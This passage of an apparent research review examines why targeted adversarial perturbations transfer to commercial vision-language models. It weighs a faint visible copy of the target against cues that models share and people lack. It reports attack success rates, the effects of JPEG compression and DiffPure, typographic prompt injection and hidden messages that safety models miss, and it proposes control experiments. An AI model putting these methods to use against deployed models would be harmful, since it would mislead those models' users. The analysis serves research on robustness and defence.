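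All 40 images were altered, and everyone had to select 20, so the four percentages must average 50% however visible the alterations were. The percentages therefore rank the attacks but are not detection rates. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the other three percentages even if their images had stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 as flagged only about 30% of the time.

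AnyAttack's images clearly look the most altered. The two versions of M-Attack are too close to separate, since their results varied by 8 to 10 points. The size of the changes doesn't explain the ranking, because participants selected SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's even though SSA-CWA changes colour values slightly more on average.

Neither study had participants describe what the perturbation looked like. A participant who correctly labelled the piano photograph "perturbed" might have seen a horse or just a patch of odd texture, and the answer would count as correct either way.

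### Picking the target from a list

Psychologists have asked people what they see in adversarial images, but almost always by offering them a choice of answers. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. In most of these, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the machine's label. Participants could look at the pictures for longer than a brief flash.

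The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Participants chose between the classifier's label and a label taken at random from another picture. They agreed with the classifier 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If people either recognised the classifier's choice or guessed, they recognised it in about 48% of cases.

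A random alternative label makes the task easy, because a golden blob fits "bagel" better than "pinwheel" on colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore also asked people to choose between the classifier's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". The share of pictures for which people tended to pick the classifier's first choice fell from 94% to 71%. In another experiment, participants chose from all 48 labels, so a random guess would match the classifier's label about 2% of the time. The classifier's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

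Much of the paper reports how many people beat chance, which sounds more impressive than it is. When participants matched labels to eight pictures resembling television static, 81% of them scored above the chance level of 12.5%. The 81% is not an accuracy rate, because someone who barely beat chance counts as much as someone who made no mistakes.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute the conclusion. They found that agreement between people and classifiers was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. The agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. In five further experiments they varied the choice of images, the alternative answers, the method of making the images and the data used to train the classifier. Once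 they controlled for these, agreement fell to near chance.

In their experiments, people rarely agreed with the label an image received, even when several networks confidently gave it the same one. Agreement was especially rare when another answer on the list shared superficial features with the image. This matters for transfer because it shows that, at least for these images, networks can agree on a label without people seeing the same thing.

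Whether viewers can pick out the target in the altered piano image could depend on which alternatives they are offered. A viewer who sees only a faint brown and green tint would probably choose "horse in a field" over "submarine", but would need to see some of the animal's shape to choose "horse" over "cow" or "deer". A high score with random alternatives would therefore be weak evidence of a visible target.

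Most of Zhou and Firestone's pictures were also unlike the altered piano. They included abstract patterns, handwritten digits and computer-drawn objects with odd textures. One experiment used photographs, but the changes were confined to a small patch near a corner, covering about 2% of the pixels. For each of the 22 pictures of this kind, participants chose the machine's label more often than a random one. The attack's creators had already noticed that some of the patches looked like miniature versions of the target.

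Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find the gibbon in the panda photograph even with a list. They attribute this more to the limits of human eyesight and screens than to any difference in how people and machines recognise objects. Their "knowable noise" conjecture is that people will tend to judge altered images to resemble the target if the noise is visible, the images are robust and transfer between systems, and the attacked system recognises ordinary images about as well as people do. M-Attack's images transfer well and are at least partly visible at ε = 16, so the conjecture would predict a recognisable horse. The results from Dujmović and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, and a tendency for such images to resemble their targets does not mean that everyone will name those targets.

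### Faint patterns on ordinary photographs

Two other papers are a closer match because they tested perturbations that cover a whole photograph within a fixed budget. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to push ten classifiers towards the wrong answer of two, such as "cat" for a dog. They used a budget of 32, chosen to be noticeable on screen but too small to change how an unhurried viewer would label the picture. They also blurred the classifiers' input to imitate the human eye, which should make the perturbations more likely to work on people.

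The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flickering patterns that cut visual processing short. They then had to choose "cat" or "dog". For comparison, some pictures carried the same perturbation turned upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but no longer lined it up with the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of this experiment and several new ones. Participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. The effect size was 0.66, measured by Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical variation in the scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

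More errors do not prove that participants saw a cat. The upright perturbation may have hidden the parts of the picture that identify a dog, leaving "cat" as the only other choice. Veerabadran and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the effect remained when 50 people had unlimited time, with error rates of 13.5% for the upright perturbation and 8.9% for the inverted one (d = 0.45).

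Their new experiments avoid the problem by showing participants two altered versions of the same photograph. One version of an omelette photo might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the participant has to say which looks more like a cat. Both versions show the same omelette, so participants can't use the original subject to choose. They had unlimited time, the perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

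| Versions shown | Participants | Choices above 50%, over all budgets | Cohen's d at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat made more cat-like, or less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| Other object altered towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
| Other object altered towards "cat", or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

(Cat and truck stand here for several classes, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

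The effect is small, but it appeared with every class tested and grew with the perturbation budget. In the last experiment, participants chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper or less damaged one. The researchers also found no good evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture in an empty sky, swayed people more than inconspicuous ones. Whether people notice an alteration may therefore have little to do with whether its content influences them.

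The perturbations swayed people much less than they swayed machines. At ε = 2 in the last experiment, people gave the answer that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, while a network that played no part in making the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If we assume that a viewer either recognises the pattern or guesses, people recognised it in 4% of trials and the network in about 71%. So if both are responding to the same faint image of a cat, the network is far better at detecting it. Pictures that swayed the network more also tended to sway people more, but the rank correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

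The mirrored perturbations are a further difficulty for the faint-picture account. People preferred the original direction to the mirrored one by 5 to 7 points. If the perturbation were simply a picture of a cat laid over the omelette, mirroring it should make little difference, because a faint cat should look as much like a cat facing left as facing right. A likely explanation is that the perturbation works together with the edges and textures already in the photograph, and mirroring disrupts this. Veerabadran and colleagues report that turning the perturbation upside down also removes most of its effect on networks, although networks may be bad at recognising upside-down cats anyway.

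This argument applies to perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues made by raising a classifier's score for a class. M-Attack instead matches the image to a photograph of the target, which may leave a more self-contained picture. Like M-Attack, though, Veerabadran and colleagues used several networks and randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture at each step.

In a further experiment at ε = 16, 396 participants judged pictures perturbed using vision transformers to be more like the target than pictures perturbed using convolutional networks, an older design that applies small filters across the picture. The effect was large (d = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people had a weak tendency to choose the picture with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). Recent transfer attacks mostly use vision transformers as surrogates, so their images may sway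 people more than older adversarial images did.

### Naming the target, or taking it for the subject

A victim model asked to describe the altered piano must produce the word "horse" without a list of options, which is much harder than choosing the more cat-like of two omelettes. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants recognised most of the pictures in the sense of spontaneously matching them to a known object. Even in the experiment that asked "What is this?", participants chose from 48 labels.

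The wording of the question also changes the results for models. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the budget of their white-box attack to 2, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target in 35.0% of image pairs if the question named it. Only 8.7% of pairs passed the full test, which also requires the model to name the target unprompted. A yes-or-no question that names the target gives the model a hint, much as a list of possible answers does for a person. A fair comparison would ask people and models the same question.

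There is better evidence on whether people mistake the target for the main subject, and it suggests they rarely do. Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants made relatively few errors when they classified single altered images, even at ε = 16. In the test with unlimited time and twice that budget, people still chose the original animal 86.5% of the time, although the only other option was the target. The older attacks in these studies may have left weaker shapes than M-Attack does. Even so, someone who looks at the altered piano for a few seconds will almost certainly still call it a piano, whether or not they also see a horse.

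It is still an open question whether people can make out the horse. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can name the target in images that transfer to vision-language models, though the literature is large and one may exist. In the closest recent work, Zhao and colleagues asked only whether an image looks altered.

Such a study would be cheap to run, but the order of the questions would matter. Viewers would first describe the altered piano in their own words, then say whether they could see anything else in it, and only then choose between similar answers like "horse", "cow" and "deer". Showing the list first would suggest answers to the open questions. Other viewers would see the same piano altered towards a bicycle. If they reported horses just as often, the reports of horses would reflect guesswork or something in the original photograph.

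The judge model could then score people's descriptions by the same rules it uses for the victim model's. If people named the horse as often in failed attacks as in successful ones, its visibility would do little to explain why some attacks transfer.

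## Whether a faint copy of the target would be enough

Applied to the piano, the faint-picture account makes three claims:

- The altered photograph contains a picture of a horse that a person could recognise.
- The victim model reports a horse because of that picture, not because of something else in the perturbation.
- A plain picture of a horse, laid over the piano just as faintly, would have the same effect.

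The photograph can count as containing a picture of a horse only if people can recognise one in it. If any pattern that makes a model classify the image as a horse counted, every successful attack would contain such a picture, and the claim that attacks work by painting a visible target would be true by definition. Some perturbations show target-like structure when amplified, but nobody knows how often people could name the target from the unamplified images.

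Checking whether the picture causes the report is harder. Yao and colleagues show a real example very close to the piano case, in which several attacks alter a photograph of a piano, with a photograph of a horse as the target. After Chain-of-Attack, GPT-5 still reported a piano and described the picture as perturbed. After AnyAttack, it mentioned a horse and used the word "overlaid". Yao and colleagues mark a horse-like outline in AnyAttack's picture and argue that it helped because it resembles real horses. "Overlaid" is a natural word for one picture lying faintly on top of another, but the perturbation contains much besides the outline, and one example can't show which part GPT-5 responded to.

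The claim that a plain picture of the target would be enough is the easiest to test. If a faded horse worked as well as an optimised perturbation, we would have little reason to think that the models share a weakness that people lack. If it failed, a looser version of the account could still be right, because the optimised perturbation might be a better drawing of the horse. For example, it might leave out the field behind the horse and place the horse over a smooth part of the piano.

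### How much of the horse fits in the budget

The simplest way to add a faint horse is to blend the two photographs. If x is the piano photograph and t is the horse photograph, the blend is

x + α(t − x),

where α is the opacity of the horse. Two colour values can differ by at most 255 levels, so the blend changes no value by more than 255α. An opacity of 16/255, or about 6.3%, therefore stays within the usual budget for any pair of photographs.

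Suppose the horse is dark, with a value of 60, and the sky behind it has a value of 200. The blend lowers a white piano key with a value of 230 by 10.7 levels where the horse covers it and by 1.9 levels where the sky does. It raises a black key with a value of 30 by 1.9 levels under the horse and by 10.7 under the sky. On either key, the part under the horse ends up 8.8 levels darker than the part under the sky. People might well see that difference on a flat grey wall with a value of 128, where it is a contrast of 3.4% in stored values, but the horse would probably disappear among the piano keys.

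The blend uses little of its budget on average. If the two photographs differ by 70 levels per colour value (an illustrative figure), the blend changes values by an average of 4.4 levels. Zhao and colleagues report a normalised ℓ1 norm of 0.031 for M-Attack at ε = 16, which is an average change of 7.9 levels. In this example, the blend has the same limit as M-Attack but changes the image little more than half as much. If the blend did not affect a victim model's output, the horse might just have been too faint.

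A fair comparison therefore has to match the total change as well as ε. One option is to compare the blend with M-Attack at ε = 8, where the average change is 4.6 levels. M-Attack still succeeded 75% of the time on Grok 4.7 at that budget, so if the blend almost never worked on the same model, that would suggest a faint copy of the target is not enough.

The other option is to strengthen the overlay. The plain blend adds α(t − x), which partly fades the piano by subtracting 6.3% of x. Adding β(t − 127.5) instead avoids this fading. It darkens the piano where the horse photograph is darker than mid-grey and lightens it elsewhere. No value of t is more than 127.5 levels from mid-grey, so β can be as high as 12.5% within the same budget. Horse and sky are then 17.6 levels apart, twice as far as in the plain blend.

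Stretching the contrast further can match the size of M-Attack's changes almost exactly. Ranking the colour values of the horse photograph from dark to light and spreading them evenly between −16 and 16 would give an average change of 8 levels. The root mean square, which gives more weight to large changes, would be 16/√3, or 9.2 levels. M-Attack's figures are 7.9 and 9.4. The result would look like a harsh, flattened version of the photograph, and making it would not require a surrogate model.

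### A control that could separate the accounts

The control would use the same pairs of photographs, description prompt and judge for every kind of altered image. It would also include the unaltered piano photograph, to show how often the victim model's description matches the target by chance. The table lists the predictions of each account in its simplest form.

| Added to the piano | If the victim reads a faint picture | If the victim shares a weakness that people lack |
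|---|---|---|
| Plain blend of the horse photograph | Reports a horse about as often as for M-Attack at ε = 8 | Rarely reports a horse |
| Contrast-stretched horse | Reports a horse about as often as for M-Attack at ε = 16 | Rarely reports a horse |
| Outline of the horse only | Often reports a horse, if people can name it from the outline | Rarely reports a horse |
| M-Attack's perturbation | Often reports a horse | Often reports a horse |
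| M-Attack's perturbation, scrambled | Rarely reports a horse | Rarely reports a horse |

Both accounts make the same predictions for M-Attack's perturbation and its scrambled version, but the control still needs them. The intact perturbation confirms that the attack works on these pairs, and the scrambled one tests whether the perturbation's arrangement matters, not just its strength.

Shuffling the perturbation's pixels would be a poor way to scramble it, because this would produce fine static that could disappear when a victim model resizes the image. A better method treats the perturbation as a sum of striped patterns, from broad to very narrow, and shifts each by a random amount. This removes the shapes but keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail. The researcher would then have to rescale the result to fit the perturbation budget.

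The outline can't match M-Attack on every measure, because lines drawn at the full 16 levels would have to cover half the picture to produce an average change of 8 levels, which is too much to count as an outline. If the victim models' outputs often mentioned a horse when given a thin outline, that would be strong evidence that a simple drawing is enough. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the outline might have been too weak.

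The stretched horse might also succeed half as often as M-Attack. That could be because M-Attack draws a better horse, or because it adds something only models respond to. Asking people to name the target in the same images would help decide between these explanations. If people found the horse more easily in M-Attack's images than in the stretched overlays, the better drawing would be a plausible explanation. If they found it more easily in the overlays while models reported it more often for M-Attack, even the looser version of the faint-picture account would be hard to defend.

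The judge should also record whether the victim still mentions the piano. Someone who notices a faint horse on a piano would normally report both, since the piano has far more contrast. Even at ε = 4, the white-box attack on Qwen3-VL sometimes replaced the source completely. A plain blend at that budget would have an opacity of only 1.6%, which seems unlikely to stop the victim from mentioning the piano. But that attack used the victim's own gradients, so it doesn't show that transferred perturbations work the same way.

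No known published study tests a plain overlay matched in this way. Li et al., Yao et al., and Zhao et al. compare their methods with other attacks, but not with a faded copy of the target. The available evidence on whether a faint copy would be enough therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Faint overlays in other experiments

*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) tested whether models could detect words that people can barely see. It used text at 25% opacity, near-black text (pixel value 5) on a black background, and near-white text (pixel value 250) on a white one. Most models still detected the words at a high rate, especially on the plain backgrounds.

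The changes on the plain backgrounds were only 5 levels, less than a third of the usual budget. Models can therefore read some faint content without any optimisation, including content that people would miss, because a model receives the stored values directly, while near-black text on a screen is barely brighter than its background. A difference between what people and models detect doesn't always indicate an adversarial pattern.

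These tests are weaker evidence about a faint horse on a piano. Letters have sharp, familiar shapes, and a flat background has no edges to obscure them. Text at 25% opacity can also change a colour value by 64 levels, four times the usual limit for a perturbation.

A test with shadows offers a good model for the missing control. In *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), the researchers removed an object's shadow from a picture and put it back at different opacities, from 0 to full strength. At each step, they asked models whether the main object cast a visible shadow. The share of "yes" answers rose smoothly with opacity:

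| Model | No shadow | Full shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.3% | 100% |

Because the rates were high even without any shadow, the control needs the untouched piano and an open question. If the researchers had tested only pictures with faint shadows, Qwen3-VL-8B would have looked very good at detecting them. A model may also report a shadow because one would be normal in the scene, whereas a horse on a piano would be unusual.

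The same gradual increase in opacity would measure an attack's strength by finding the opacity at which a plain blend succeeds as often. Suppose a victim model's descriptions mentioned a plainly blended horse in half of the images once the horse's opacity reached 30%, and M-Attack had the same success rate at ε = 16. On the illustrative figures above, the blend would need an average change of 21 levels to match the success rate M-Attack achieves with 8. Repeating the measurement with people would show whether M-Attack also makes the horse easier for them to see.

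### Hidden pictures that people see and models miss

Other experiments use pictures designed to contain a second picture. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) built a test called HC-Bench from 112 generated scenes, half with hidden words and half with hidden objects such as faces, animals and vehicles. They used ControlNet, which makes an image generator follow a given layout, so that the buildings or trees in a scene form the hidden shape. They kept the effect strong enough for people to perceive the shape.

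When the researchers asked eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether anything else was hidden in the picture, no model identified more than 5.4% of the hidden words or objects. A follow-up question that revealed the answer raised the best score to only 10.7%. But when the researchers shrank the pictures, the models identified 91% to 100% of the hidden content. When they tested one picture more closely, widths of 32 to 128 pixels worked best. Changing the brightness and contrast hardly helped.

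The models in this test failed to recognize shapes much stronger than anything a budget of 16 levels allows. This counts against a simple argument for the faint-picture account, that a model will recognize the horse if a person can see it. Li, Cai and Wang think the models rely too much on local texture and too little on the overall arrangement.

If so, a plain blend or an outline might do badly as a control even though people could see the horse, and M-Attack might do better because it adds fine, target-like texture. This would fit the shoe example, in which M-Attack added giraffe patterns and AnyAttack added the outline of a giraffe. The two accounts would also be hard to tell apart, because a model that responds to a patch of giraffe-like texture is using something people can see, but may give that texture far more weight as evidence of a giraffe than a person would.

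The hidden shapes in HC-Bench are strong light and dark areas of the scene, unlike the faint pattern added to the piano. Shrinking an HC-Bench picture removes the detail that distracts from the hidden shape, but shrinking the altered piano image would leave the piano just as strong. Shrinking could still show whether the effective pattern is broad or fine, since a broad horse shape should survive at 64 pixels and fine texture should not.

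More recent work suggests that shrinking the image doesn't always help. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) studies hateful messages hidden in generated scenes, which safety models can miss even when people can read them. In its tests, no single filter revealed every message. Combining several transformed views of each picture worked better on HC-Bench than shrinking alone.

Models also have trouble with overlapping words. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) fused English words so that their letters overlapped. Models never recognised the hardest ones, such as "checksum", and recognised the easiest, such as "keyboard", between 39% and 56% of the time.

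*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) is closer to the altered piano because its images contain two complete texts in the same place, one in thin outlines and one in soft shading. The researchers asked people to write down every text they could read without guessing. They either simply asked models to transcribe all the text or gave them step-by-step instructions for finding both layers. According to the paper's subtitle, the models read only one of two legible layers.

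If models tend to describe only one layer of a double image, that might explain why a victim model's output mentions a horse and leaves out the piano, but not why it mentions the horse, which is by far the weaker layer. The optimisation must somehow give the horse more influence on the output than its contrast suggests. A better drawing of the horse might do some of that, but so might a pattern that affects the encoder in ways people would never notice.

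### The most noticeable attack is not the most successful

AnyAttack's weak transfer to GPT-5 has already cast doubt on the idea that a more obvious picture makes a better attack. Its images are also easier for people to pick out than M-Attack's, and it changes colour values by nearly 14 levels on average, compared with about 8 for M-Attack. Yet when Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 pairs at ε = 16, M-Attack had the higher success rate on every victim:

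| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39% | 87% |

The gap is small for the three GPT models and very large for Gemini and Grok. If the attacks differed only in how clearly they painted the same horse, the gap should be similar across victims. The uneven gap suggests that the attacks also add different kinds of pattern, and that victims respond differently to them. For example, fine texture might affect Gemini and Grok more than the GPT models.

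However, AnyAttack's images may stand out because of their template-like disturbance rather than because the horse is clearer. The comparison is evidence against the idea that more visible alterations transfer better, but it doesn't show whether making the target more visible improves transfer.

Models can also notice an alteration without reporting the target. Yao and colleagues gave four models a list of things to look for and asked them to judge whether images showed signs of manipulation. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and Grok-4 flagged 94% to 99% of AttackVLM's images, although that attack made them report the target only about 3% of the time. Claude-3.5 flagged 97% of AnyAttack's images and reported the target in 7.0% of cases, while it flagged 1% of M-Attack's images and reported the target in 12.4%.

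Yao and colleagues conclude that Claude-3.5 gains robustness by being less sensitive to fine detail, and they show an example in which it fails to detect noise that people can easily see. Either account could explain this robustness, as with Claude 3.7 and the pairs of surrogates. Claude-3.5 may not detect the faint horse, or its encoder may respond less to the patterns that fool the surrogates.

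### Compression, purification and unfamiliar sources

Ordinary pictures survive image processing, so an attack that also survives it may seem more likely to contain a real picture. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 after JPEG compression and after DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. They also replaced the source photographs with aerial images and chest X-rays. The table gives the attack success rates.

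| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, untreated | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Aerial images as sources | 93% | 73% | 97% |
| Chest X-rays as sources | 97% | 83% | 95% |

JPEG compression mainly discards weak, fine detail, so the effective part of the perturbation can't consist only of such detail. Yao and colleagues found something similar with Gaussian smoothing, a slight blur, which lowered FOA-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 75.8% to 58.7% and PSI's from 78.6% to 61.1%. A faint horse should survive both treatments reasonably well, but so should any other fairly coarse pattern, whether or not it looks like a horse. Attacks that use random crops already tend to produce patterns that survive enlargement.

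AnyAttack's results don't settle whether GPT-4o was relying on something finer than a visible outline. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 42% in Li and colleagues' experiments without compression, but only 5% in Zhao and colleagues' with it. If compression caused that drop, that would suggest it was, because JPEG at quality 75 rarely makes a visible outline disappear. But compression may have had little to do with the low score, because AnyAttack also scored only 4% to 5% on uncompressed aerial images and X-rays in Zhao and colleagues' tests on the same three victims.

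DiffPure is much more destructive. It adds an amount of noise set by t, then uses a diffusion model to clean the image by filling in whatever looks most plausible. If t counts steps on the usual 1,000-step schedule, the noise is typically about 12 levels at t = 25 and 31 levels at t = 75, compared with an average change of about 10 levels for M-Attack-V2. According to Zhao and colleagues, DiffPure at t = 75 comes close to generating the picture anew.

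The attack's failure at t = 75 doesn't favour either account. A diffusion model would probably remove a faint horse from a photo of a piano, since such photos rarely contain one, and it would also remove patterns that mean nothing to people. Running the plain and stretched overlays through DiffPure would show whether it removes ordinary faint pictures just as readily.

The images treated at t = 25 are more promising, because M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 72% of them with GPT-4o. M-Attack's success rate fell to 43%, although the two attacks had been almost equal before treatment. If people could see the horse in the original images but not in the treated ones that still fooled GPT-4o, a visible horse could not explain those successes. If people and GPT-4o stopped detecting the horse at about the same value of t, that would support the faint-picture account.

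Zhao and colleagues see the results on aerial images and X-rays as a test of whether their method depends on shortcuts found in ordinary photographs. These source images contain fewer distinct objects and have different textures, yet the attack worked about as well on them. The target, however, is still an ordinary photograph, so a faint picture of it would look as natural as before.

The faint-picture account might predict a higher success rate on X-rays, because a faint horse would be easier to see against their smooth grey areas than against piano keys. M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude 3.7 rose from 67% on photographs to 83% on X-rays. But M-Attack's rate on the same model was lower on X-rays, at 31%, than the 37% that Li and colleagues report for photographs. Attacks on the other two victim models already succeeded so often on photographs that their rates had little room to rise.

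Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation for the rise, that Claude 3.7 has weaker priors about such images. An encoder that recognises little in the source may be easier to push towards any target, visible or not. The rise would support the faint-picture account only if people also found the targets easier to name on X-rays than on photographs.

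## Whether transfer occurs without a visible target

According to the shared-vulnerability account, models trained on similar photographs learn similar cues, including some that people never use. A perturbation that adds those cues for one set of encoders would then work on other encoders too, so a victim model could report a horse in a picture where nobody can find one.

A clear case of transfer without a visible target would be an attack that makes an unfamiliar victim model output a chosen target at a high rate, on images in which people can't identify that target. No published attack seems to meet all of these conditions, although several meet some.

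### Cues that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known version of the account in their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They studied image classifiers, years before attacks on today's commercial vision-language models.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Take a task with two classes, and write the correct label y as +1 for a horse and −1 for a piano. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the budget allows:

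useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Here E is the average over all pictures. Suppose one feature measures how horse-like a picture's outlines are, and another measures a fine texture that happens to be common in photographs of horses. Both might have an average of 0.7 on ordinary pictures. If an attacker can lower the outline feature by only 0.2, its average stays positive at 0.5. If they can lower the texture feature by 1.5, its average falls to −0.8, and the feature now points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call the texture a non-robust feature. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using such features.

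Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They altered a photograph of, say, a dog until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled the altered photograph "cat". They trained a new classifier from scratch on a set of these pictures, most of which look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
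|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine. The last row is the most telling because every dog in that version has the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the dogs' outlines would get real dogs wrong. A classifier could reach 43.7% accuracy there only by learning from the perturbations.

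If the patterns that fooled the first classifier also help to sort real photographs, other models trained on such photographs will probably learn them too, and the same perturbation will fool those models. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with several network designs. The designs that learned most from the altered pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations from another network.

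The experiment doesn't show that the patterns are invisible. Robust features are defined by a perturbation budget, not by what people can see, so a person could still recognise a non-robust pattern if it were stronger. The CIFAR-10 perturbations changed colour values by only about 2 levels (root mean square), which makes them hard to see whatever they contain. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suggest that the altered dogs contained faint traces of real cats and that the new classifier learned partly from those traces. If they are right, the most famous experiment supporting the shared-vulnerability account also fits the faint-picture account.

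### Bugs, and slightly robust surrogates

Nakkiran replied in the same year with *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*. He optimised changes to pictures to fool one network, while avoiding changes that would fool others trained for the same task. A new classifier trained on these pictures with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about real photographs. He also built a toy task of telling dark squares from light ones, with noisy pixels and some wrong labels. Non-robust features don't help with this task, but the networks he trained on it were still easy to fool.

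Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one trained network. Ilyas and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, and together the two findings suggest that perturbations transfer when they use cues the models share rather than quirks of one encoder. M-Attack's crops and multiple encoders help remove some of these quirks while the attacker computes the perturbation. However, the cues that models share need not be visible to people.

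*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) connected transfer more closely to robust features. It used surrogates that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns to label altered pictures correctly. Surrogates trained against very small perturbations produced much better targeted transfer than ordinary ones, even from an older convolutional network to a vision transformer. Training against larger perturbations eventually made targeted transfer worse. Springer and colleagues concluded that the features of slightly robust networks overlap most with those of other networks.

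Robust features tend to look meaningful to people, and a simple calculation helps explain why. Menn and colleagues consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. If two neighbouring pixels almost always have the same brightness, only the sum of their weights matters on ordinary pictures, so weights of 3 and −2 would work as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most one level can shift the first classifier's score by 5, by raising one pixel and lowering its neighbour. Across a whole picture, such changes look like static. The same attacker can shift the second classifier's score by at most 1, by moving both pixels the same way. Adversarial training favours the second set of weights because they limit the damage. To fool the resulting network, an attacker has to change neighbouring pixels together, which forms patches and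 edges that people also use.

Springer and colleagues' finding gives some support to both accounts. A little robustness makes features more meaningful to people and improves targeted transfer, as the faint-picture account predicts. But the most robust networks, whose features usually look the most meaningful, were not the best surrogates. This may be because ordinary victims use many non-robust cues that a very robust surrogate does not use. It may also be because making a very robust surrogate predict the target class takes a stronger picture than the budget allows.

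In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and their co-authors found that non-robust features from ordinary classifiers were much less useful to models that learn in other ways, such as by comparing images or filling in missing parts. A non-robust feature that many classifiers share may therefore have little effect on a commercial model trained differently.

### Building-like patterns with no target

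*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations that often make a model's output differ from what people see in the picture. The attack computes a single universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. Its untargeted form only pushes each altered picture's embedding away from the original's. The perturbation budget is 12 levels, and the attack uses a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders. At each step, it mostly selects the encoders that the current pattern fools least.

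The researchers tested the pattern on nine other CLIP encoders. Averaged over eight sets of pictures, the relative drop in accuracy was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6% with a pool of 64. The same pattern also lowered caption scores on ordinary photographs by 64.1% for BLIP-2 and 29.6% for LLaVA, two open vision-language models.

Many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, even though no one specified a building. Huang and colleagues think this comes from the encoders' training images. When they replaced the surrogates with CLIP encoders further trained on aerial and satellite images, the patterns resembled such images instead.

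They also gave altered pictures to one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders and recorded which class it chose most often:

| Set of pictures | Most frequent answer | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ray | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ship | 87.6% |
| German traffic signs | Ice warning | 76.0% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Cheese factory | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | Jay | 18.0% |
| Food101 | Cheese plate | 16.7% |

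Huang and colleagues conclude that people and models find different things in the patterns. Some rows are weak evidence for this, because a classifier can only output labels from its list, and the lists of foods and traffic signs include no buildings. The results for CIFAR-100 and SUN397 are stronger evidence. CIFAR-100 includes castles, houses and skyscrapers, but the encoder still assigned the label "ray", a flat fish, almost every time.

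The captions from full vision-language models fit the visible pattern better. For a photograph of a mountain stream, LLaVA reported "a book cover with a picture of a river and a building". For a glowing waterfall, it again mentioned a book cover and a building. Neither photograph seems to have contained a building, but a book cover is a sensible guess for a picture with lettering across it, and a person might well say something similar. These are only a few printed examples, but they show that a model's response can look stranger when it has to choose from a fixed list of classes than when it answers an open question.

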